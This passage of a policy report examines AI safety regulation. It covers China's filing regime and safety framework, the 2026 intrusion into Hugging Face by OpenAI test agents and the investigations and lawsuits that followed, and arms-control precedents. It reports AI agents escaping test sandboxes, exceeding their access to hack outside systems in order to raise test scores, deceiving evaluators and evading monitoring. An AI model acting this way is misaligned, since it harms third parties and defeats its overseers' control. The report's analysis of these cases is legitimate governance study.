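The number of services on the official lists of approved services rose from 302 at the end of 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*) to 748 a year later (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The CAC added 48 in January and February 2026 and, Digital Policy Alert reports, another 72 in March and April. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot are on the list. The CAC publishes only the services that pass,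 so outsiders cannot calculate how many fail or how many companies had to change a model before passing.

The penalties come mostly from national campaigns that last a few months:

- The first phase of the 2025 campaign led to action against more than 3,500 AI products and nearly 3,700 accounts, as summarised in MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) lists some of the targets in that city: tools that undress people in photographs, unauthorised cloning of faces and voices, and unregistered AI services.
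- Regulators penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a drive against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). The offences included invented stories and impersonation of public figures.
- The campaign of 2026 had led to action against more than 14,000 AI products by July. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) also counts over 6 million deleted posts, 26,000 closed accounts and nine open-source datasets taken down.

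According to MLex's summary, authorities removed all 14,000 products, but *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, says in Chinese that authorities "dealt with" them, which could include a warning or an order to fix something. Removals from app stores and websites still put China at enforcement level 4, which it has reached far more often than any other government described here.

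Other authorities have acted on privacy and fraud-like offences. In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre named 35 apps, including the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, that had illegally collected personal data (OECD, *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi*, 2025). Police have published cases about AI-generated rumours and one in which someone faked an interview with a police officer to attract customers.

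The 2026 campaign came closest to examining model safety. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) says officials would check whether large models were registered and had safety review mechanisms. But the offences it lists are disinformation, harm to minors, distortion of literary classics and "digital swill", meaning low-quality AI content. There are no cases about weapons or loss of control, but no binding rule yet requires developers to test models for these risks.

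### The national framework

China's main document on catastrophic AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance and has published a new version of the framework every September since 2024.

The first version already included a scenario of losing control. In it, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for power. Version 2.0 added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that Version 2.0 also addresses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and introduces a scheme for grading risks.

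TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more concrete because it draws on real events. It warns that models may deceive their evaluators, hide what they can do or refuse a user's instructions. One passage describes models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and entered real systems outside. It names no company but fits the Hugging Face incident. The preface warns that self-improving AI could develop in ways that humans can neither predict nor control. The framework also calls for work on shared principles for catastrophic risks.

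The framework proposes controls for AI agents similar to those an employer applies to staff. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, explains that each agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and that a human should approve high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. The commentary also notes that catastrophic risk is one of many risks the document lists, including foreign export controls on chips and threats to state ideology.

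The framework is not compulsory, and nobody can be fined for ignoring the framework itself. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it "serves as a benchmark" and that regulators may follow it when they supervise companies. A Chinese company therefore has more reason to take it seriously than an American company has to follow a think tank's advice.

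Parts of China's guidance on catastrophic risk may become binding. A May 2026 policy from the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry treats "operational loss of control" as a security risk. CNA reports that the policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. In July the standards authority approved the drafting of a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry bulletin. The planning commission said that same week that it would speed up work on a general AI law, which China still lacks.

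### What Chinese companies have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, starting in December 2024. An expanded text in July 2025 added promises to prevent risks from frontier AI and to cooperate internationally, according to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, was to follow up with the signatories through disclosures and tests.

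AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of such promises, and that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. The most detailed Chinese safety framework came instead from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which published it with Concordia AI in July 2025, along with results from its own tests of frontier risks.

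CAICT has since developed some of the tests that the companies' promises would require. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes its February 2026 benchmark, which covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But companies choose whether to take part, so one that expects a bad result can stay away. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register.

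Companies may not do much more unless the government requires it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations at China's main AI conference, found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. Some people there blamed American chip controls for leaving laboratories with too little computing power for tests. That may be part of the reason, but a company with enough computing power to train a frontier model usually has enough to test it.

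### Whether the content controls could be extended

If laboratories do mainly what the state requires, China could improve their behaviour by requiring more, and it is well placed to do so quickly. TC260 wrote both the framework and the 2024 test standard, and the CAC guides TC260's work on the framework and runs the filings. The two bodies could add questions about weapons or agents to the test without a new law. Provincial offices already process hundreds of filings a year, and companies are used to waiting. In 2023, according to CNA, they held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. California would need to pass a statute to delay a release in this way, and the European Commission can restrict a model only after a long procedure.

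The tests would be much harder to carry out than to order. An official can read an answer about a banned political subject and see at once whether it is acceptable. To learn whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, an evaluator needs biologists, a comparison with what the person could do without the model, and a way to get the model to show its full capabilities. A refusal shows only that the safeguards worked on that question. Testing for loss of control requires watching a model use tools for hours, and the model may behave differently if it detects the test.

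The content test's pass mark would also be far too low for catastrophic risks. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden requests still answers one in twenty. If each attempt is independent, someone who asks twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A government may tolerate that failure rate for rude remarks about a historical figure, but not for instructions to make a nerve agent.

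Some of the skills carry over, since a company that can train a model to refuse political questions can use similar methods for questions about weapons. Consistent with this, Concordia AI's monitoring report for the first quarter of 2026, announced in its *AI Safety in China*, found that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving while their safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around a sandbox that the UK AI Security Institute used for testing. The 2024 content test included no check for that ability.

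Chinese officials acknowledge part of the problem. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the CAC, says in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on China National Radio's website (央广网), that China urgently needs regular professional testing of safety guardrails and of contaminated training data. These are simpler subjects than biological weapons or deception. CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab have more relevant experience, so the CAC could ask them to run the tests. Two institutions would struggle to examine hundreds of services in depth, but they could manage the handful of frontier models among them, which pose most of the danger.

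It is less clear that the government wants to do this soon. According to Asia Society, regulators still concentrate on information security and content, and proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get far. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control from human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The mandatory agent standard and the new framework suggest that these priorities are changing. In September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

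Even a good test would leave a gap for models that a company is still developing or uses only internally, as the EU's rules do, and China's gap would arguably be wider. At least seven Chinese developers also publish the weights of powerful models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI. Suspending a chatbot does not affect copies that people have already downloaded, so a test for catastrophic risk would have to take place before the developer publishes the weights. It would also have to measure what the model can do without its safeguards, because users can remove its refusals with further training.

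## The Hugging Face incident and the legal action that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. No AI statute clearly covered the attack, so American officials turned to general law: consumer protection, negligence, public nuisance and the power to demand documents. They have opened several investigations and asked courts to restrict how OpenAI develops models, partly because of harms unrelated to hacking. By early December, no authority had announced a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

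### Who knew what, and when

About 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how a hacking test would score them. Mission Local's account and the reports that OpenAI and METR published in August give these dates:

- May: OpenAI detected irregular activity.
- June to July: during an internal test, agents gained internet access that they were not supposed to have.
- 11 to 13 July: agents attacked Hugging Face.
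- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- 20 July: OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.
- 26 August: OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack.

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out who was behind it, even though OpenAI was running the test. As a technology company, Hugging Face had the skills to spot an intruder, but a small charity might not have noticed the attack.

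The activity in May could matter most in court, because negligence depends partly on what a company could have foreseen. If OpenAI saw agents misbehave in a similar way in May, it would struggle to argue that the July attack was unforeseeable. Minor or different signs would be much weaker evidence. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that it was an open question what OpenAI knew and when, but that it seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite red flags.

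### What the outside investigators left out

METR and Redwood could not answer that question because of OpenAI's terms of access. They examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the early signs and the company's response. This period began about four weeks after the end of May and ended on the last day of the attack, a week before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely culprits.

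The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to look into how effective the relevant safeguards were, how far the security failures went, or how well OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem. They could describe in detail how the agents behaved, but could not say whether OpenAI had been careless. Calvin thought they did a good job but said their report barely touched on the company's organisational failures.

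A narrow inquiry has the advantage of speed. The two organisations published their findings about six weeks after the attack, which would have been difficult if they had also reviewed OpenAI's management. A company that expects lawsuits also has a reason not to invite outsiders to write about its mistakes. But a court hearing a negligence claim would have to ask about those mistakes, and only someone who can compel answers is likely to get them.

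### Intrusions that surfaced later

Other intrusions took much longer to come out. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified the Australian government at least two months later, in September. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* notes that OpenAI published six reports on misbehaving models that month, none about the Australian case.

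Mission Local mentions an even earlier case, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May. The public learned of OpenAI's connection only when Reuters reported it in September. It is unclear whether the hijacking was part of the irregular activity that OpenAI says it detected that month.

In late September the company disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Florida's attorney general has since used considerably different wording in court, citing attempted hacks of American government sites. In most of these cases, the developer was the first to describe what had happened.

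Other companies besides OpenAI have been affected. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Meta and Google have also publicised unauthorised access by their agents.

These may be a small part of the total. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, relay an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are looking into tens of thousands of incidents. That number includes not only agents that hijacked websites but also agents that bypassed guardrails or tried to avoid monitoring. Most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real harm. But if even one in a thousand involved a break-in, there would be dozens of victims, some of whom may not know it.

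A deadline for incident reports would help only in some cases. Such deadlines start when the company learns what happened, so one would have sped up the notice to Australia only if OpenAI had known about the access for some time. If OpenAI found it only when it searched old records in September, a duty to search those records regularly would have helped more. Late notice also makes it harder for a victim to find out what an agent saw, because many organisations keep access logs for only a few months.

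### Questions and subpoenas

Australia's parliament took up the portal case in a hearing. A hearing can put a company's answers on the public record, but only a regulator or a court could fine the company or order it to change its practices.

In the United States, a group of states led by Iowa sent OpenAI questions about its conduct, which is only level 1 enforcement. A multistate letter in August demanded transparency and accountability (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Alabama went further on 24 August, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena in an investigation into what he called the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

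The subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General published, defines the "July 2026 Intrusion" broadly. The definition covers the attack that OpenAI and Hugging Face have described, and any other event connected with an incident that month in which an OpenAI model or agent accessed a computer, account or database without permission. OpenAI therefore cannot limit its answers to what is already public. But because the definition is restricted to July, it does not by itself cover the German case from May or the Australian one from June.

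California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August, although a state official had said the attack fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By then the inquiry had expanded to other cybersecurity incidents involving the company. Bonta said developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, including during testing.

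California law lets the state's department heads subpoena documents for an investigation and ask a court to enforce the subpoenas. Bonta can therefore ask about the subjects that METR and Redwood agreed not to look into. What he finds could support a case under SB 53 or under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

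OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information. It said that since the incident it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems and notified affected organisations. Those changes came before the subpoena, so they cannot have resulted from it. California also sued OpenAI in the week of 16 November, which keeps the state at level 2 until a court rules.

Federal authorities have disclosed less about what they are doing. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the inquiry started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The commission can compel companies to hand over documents, but it usually cannot fine a company for an unfair or deceptive practice until it has obtained an order and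 shown that the company disobeyed it.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, Axios reported. Congressional committees can subpoena witnesses, but Congress cannot punish a company for past negligence. Mission Local wrote that month that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

A much larger investigation was already under way before the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reports that 42 state attorneys general, led by New York's Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June. They asked about advertising, personal data, the treatment of minors, sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users) and safety policies. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the states, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company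 says*. Consumer law normally deals with issues like these and is less suited to an attack by agents that no consumer was using.

### Florida's lawsuit

Florida has tried to make that law cover model development too. Attorney General James Uthmeier sued on 1 June, six weeks before the attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) blames ChatGPT for helping mass shooters, encouraging suicide and making teenagers dependent on it. The suit followed a review of ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Florida had also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting, and that investigation was continuing when the state sued.

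The defendants are five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, whom Florida wants to hold personally liable. There are ten counts:

- Four rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Florida alleges that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe and reliable while knowing otherwise, released it without adequate safety testing, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.
- Two allege negligence and gross negligence. OpenAI allegedly failed to design a safe product, test it adequately and warn users, although the harm was foreseeable.
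- Two treat ChatGPT as a defective product, one for its design and the other for the lack of warnings.
- One alleges fraudulent claims that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It is the only count that leaves out Altman.
- The last alleges a public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or safety of the community as a whole, and asks the court to end it.

The design count brings existential risk into an ordinary product liability claim. One way to prove a design defective is to show that the product's dangers outweigh its benefits. Florida includes human extinction among those dangers, citing warnings from OpenAI and Altman themselves. The argument is ingenious, but the court would have to weigh the everyday benefits of a chatbot against a disaster of unknown probability. The claims about suicide and violence are much easier to try because they concern particular people and conversations.

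The nuisance count is also uncertain because states that used the same theory against opioid manufacturers had mixed results. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law does not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. Florida's courts do not have to follow that ruling, but OpenAI will probably cite it.

The consumer counts carry civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a company acts wilfully if it should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. That is a hundredth of the maximum under California's SB 53, but a consumer case can involve far more violations. Florida would have to prove just over 25,000 violations for the penalties to exceed the $250 million needed to deter the company in the earlier example. It alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the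 state use ChatGPT, so that claim alone might be enough if a court counted each child as a violation. But OpenAI could avoid such a penalty in future by checking users' ages, without changing how it trains or tests its models.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI first tried to move the case to federal court. It argued that the suit raised a question of federal law because Florida cited the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). On 10 July Florida asked Judge Aileen Cannon to send the case back. It said it was suing only under Florida law and had cited the federal act only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair.

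Cannon agreed with Florida. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September that she had found no federal jurisdiction and rejected the argument for "complete preemption", a doctrine that turns a state claim into a federal one when a federal statute takes over its subject entirely. She wrote that the defendants had "clearly" failed to meet the requirements. Her decision sent the case back to state court without deciding whether OpenAI did anything wrong, and OpenAI can still argue there that federal law overrides particular claims.

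OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes its statement that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes. OpenAI has developed this defence in separate suits by victims' families and survivors. In October, it asked a federal court to dismiss three of these suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked for dismissal again in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). One widow has also had to argue that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says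 Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

If Florida's courts accepted that ChatGPT is not a product, the two product counts would fail, but the consumer, negligence and nuisance claims could survive. The arguments about information and speech would be much weaker in a case about hacking, because nobody else commits the crime when an agent breaks into a server, and it would be odd to call the intrusion speech.

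### The motion to restrict model development

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case is decided. By then Florida could cite the Hugging Face attack, the Australian case and the American government websites. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) lists six requests. Most concern ChatGPT, including a ban on offering it to minors in Florida and a safety warning at every login. The most ambitious request would stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safeguards and third-party approval.

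A party seeking a temporary injunction normally has to show that it will probably win the case and will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Florida argues that it needs to show only that it will probably win, because the legislature expressly allowed injunctions under the consumer act. If the court agrees, Florida won't have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, which would be very hard.

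Florida relies heavily on statements by OpenAI's own people as evidence. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council five days earlier that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will be able to control them. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had warned that month of a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Uthmeier's lawyers wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*.

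These statements show that OpenAI knows about the danger, but not that it broke Florida's consumer law. The claim that OpenAI designs its products without adequate safety testing comes closest to connecting that law to model development. But the act covers "trade or commerce", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, not on sale. Florida could reply that such tests are part of making products that OpenAI will later sell to Floridians. The state wrote its complaint before the attack, so amending it would help.

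OpenAI responded publicly that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also said it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". That is a reasonable point, since an order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to continue. The pause was a weaker answer, because it ended three days after Florida filed the motion, without the independent approval that Florida had asked the court to require.

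The motion for a temporary injunction was still pending in mid-November, according to court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Digital Policy Alert's case tracker, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), also listed no ruling at that time. Temporary injunctions are meant for matters that cannot wait for a trial, but OpenAI had resumed training its models six weeks earlier.

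### Whether Florida can reach training in California

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but Florida says the court has authority over the company because people use ChatGPT in Florida. Tom's Hardware notes that the provision Florida cites makes injunctions "effective throughout the state", and takes this to mean that an order would have no force elsewhere. No court has ruled on this point.

That reading may be slightly too strict, because a court with authority over a defendant can sometimes order it to act elsewhere. But Florida would be asking one county's court to supervise research on the other side of the country, under a statute that protects consumers in Florida. The Constitution also limits how far a state can control business in other states. The Supreme Court read that limit narrowly in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on how farmers must house pigs, even in other states,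 but those rules applied only to pork sold in California.

A similar order would be more likely to survive an appeal. The court could forbid OpenAI from offering new models in Florida unless an independent body had approved their development. OpenAI could then either accept the approval process everywhere or keep new models out of a state with about 7% of the American population. If approval took months, it might prefer to lose those sales for a while. The order also would not cover models that OpenAI uses only internally.

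Cases in California are especially important because its courts would not face this problem of distance. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups accuse the companies of knowingly creating catastrophic risks and of handing over AI research to AI. The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance.

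The plaintiffs may have trouble showing that they have standing to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. Someone who sues over a public nuisance must generally have suffered a special injury of their own, but a risk of extinction threatens everyone equally. OpenAI had already used a similar argument against a man in Hawaii who wanted a court to bar it from operating there. It told a federal judge that possible future harms from AI are not an injury, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

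State attorneys general avoid most of this difficulty because they sue on behalf of the public. Hindustan Times reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October in courts across the country, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Nobody currently knows how to ensure that, so the order would amount to a ban if a court took the condition literally.

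### What general law can do without an AI statute

The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "no law has an AI exemption". The main advantage of general law is that officials could use it without waiting for a legislature or determining whether a model had crossed a compute threshold. Alabama does not need a frontier AI law to subpoena records about agents that OpenAI was only testing.

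General law can also be expensive for a company. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentions that Florida and New Mexico rejected an $18 billion settlement with Meta over child-safety claims. The amount is thousands of times the maximum fine for a single violation under any state frontier law.

According to Engadget, Canadian regulators demanded changes from OpenAI in February after a report that the company had flagged the account of the alleged gunman in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge but had not told the police about his threats. OpenAI then agreed to new policies for working with Canadian law enforcement. If the regulators' demands caused this, it would be a case of enforcement level 5 without any AI statute, but public outrage may have mattered as much.

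But all these cases began after people had been hurt. Florida is asking for an injunction, which can in principle prevent harm, but its evidence consists largely of past injuries and incidents. A negligence claim for damages requires actual damage, so a near miss is not enough. Relying on lawsuits over past harm works tolerably well for dangers that cause many small accidents before a large one, but it fails if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

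Anti-hacking law has a different gap. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but there is no evidence that anyone at the company wanted them to. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that an agent's goals count as its developer's intent, or that OpenAI knew enough to be treated as if it had intended the attack.

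Deception law depends on what a company tells its customers. Florida can challenge the claim that ChatGPT is safe, but a developer that openly describes its models as dangerous isn't deceiving anyone and may keep building them. Using executives' warnings as evidence could also discourage such warnings. A company that wants to sell shares can't stay completely silent, though, because securities law requires it to tell investors about serious risks. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing reportedly warns of existential risk.

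The hardest problem for a court would be deciding what OpenAI should have done. Florida wants a third party to approve new models but relies on no statute that sets out who is qualified, which tests a model must pass or how much risk is acceptable. A judge in Highlands County would have to settle these questions with the help of experts hired by each side. Judges do this in medical negligence cases, where they can draw on established professional practice and many earlier rulings, but neither exists for frontier developers.

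The attorneys general seem to recognise this. Bonta and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers. Uthmeier is asking a court to restrain OpenAI under existing law, but in September he also called for new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes.

Until legislators set a standard, courts may have to use the ones companies have written for themselves. If a developer failed to take the precautions in its safety framework, that would be useful evidence of negligence, even in a state without a frontier AI law.

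## Nuclear, chemical and biological rules as precedents

Governments have had rules to prevent mass death from reactors, nerve agents and dangerous germs for decades, and have enforced them far more reliably against organisations at home than against other states. In 1987 the American nuclear regulator closed a power plant one week after hearing that its operators slept on duty. In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's nuclear inspectorate, still could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, 17 months after the agency's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations.

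### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to make nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections, called safeguards. Each state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the state's records. If material is missing or the state does not cooperate, the agency's 35-member board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

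Auditing the material a state declares does not reveal a secret programme. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly at the same site. The full extent of the programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council ordered it to disarm. Inspectors with much wider powers then dismantled it. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places at short notice and lets them take environmental samples, but each state can choose whether to accept it.

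Inspectors did catch North Korea understating its plutonium work. In 1992 it declared a small amount of plutonium, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused a special inspection of two waste sites, and the board referred it to the Security Council in 1993. The Council only urged it to comply. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty weeks later. The Council first imposed sanctions in 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb.

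The IAEA board first referred Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and by 2010 the Council had passed six resolutions, four of which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and gave up most of its enriched stock. The sanctions probably helped bring this about, so the deal comes close to enforcement level 5, a documented change of conduct. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% needed for weapons.

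On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. According to an IAEA report whose text the Iranian site Tabnak published, the agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and then withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

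In June 2026 the IAEA board voted 21 to 3 to order Iran to account for its enriched uranium (JNS, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*). That September it voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* notes that sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China, which both voted against the referral, can veto them.

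The sites remain closed to inspectors despite the referral. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other site, so the IAEA cannot conclude that Iran has kept all its declared material in peaceful use. The agency has never inspected a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan and "does not know" exactly where it is, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Iran had still not provided the missing information as of 18 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

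Iran replies that normal inspections are impossible during a war. Its mission in Vienna adds, in a note published by the Iranian news agency Mehr, that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. This fairly explains some of the delay, since the IAEA itself thought Iran too dangerous for its staff in 2025. It does not explain why Iran failed to answer questions about undeclared sites in the years before the attacks, or why it cannot at least report in writing what happened to the uranium.

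The attacks were an attempt to stop Iran's programme by force, outside the treaty. Before them, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Because of the attacks, the inspectors lost most of their knowledge of the programme and could no longer say how much of this uranium was left or where it was.

### Chemical weapons

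The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better record. It has been in force since 1997 and bans chemical weapons for all members, including the great powers. Each member must declare its stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify the work. By July 2023, members had declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these that month.

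This was a major achievement, but it depended on states being willing to disarm, and Syria was not. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under American and Russian pressure, after a suspected sarin attack near Damascus had killed more than 1,000 people. The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes how Syria surrendered the arsenal it had declared, hid part of its programme and obstructed inspections. It declared 26 sites, and the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more. Syrian forces kept using sarin and chlorine.

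The OPCW could originally establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but it had no mandate to say who. A joint team with the UN had that mandate until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The following year, OPCW members voted to let the organisation attribute attacks itself. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state. Russia, Syria's ally, could not block the suspension because no country has a veto in the OPCW.

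The finding took years, and the punishment was mild. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension "largely symbolic". The Syrian government began cooperating only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Inspectors then entered previously undeclared sites and found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026. The revolution was the main reason for Syria's cooperation, though the suspension may have given the new government another reason, since it wanted those rights back.

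The convention also allows challenge inspections, a much stronger power that might have exposed the hidden sites earlier. Any member can demand one at short notice, at any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The suspected state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only with a three-quarters majority. No member has ever demanded one. A government that does so has to reveal what it suspects, and it risks finding nothing and facing a demand in return. During a civil war, inspectors might also have been unable to reach the site. The power may still deter some cheating, but it has gone unused for almost 30 years, so a state that cheats has little reason to expect a challenge inspection.

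### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectorate and does not require states to declare their laboratories. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

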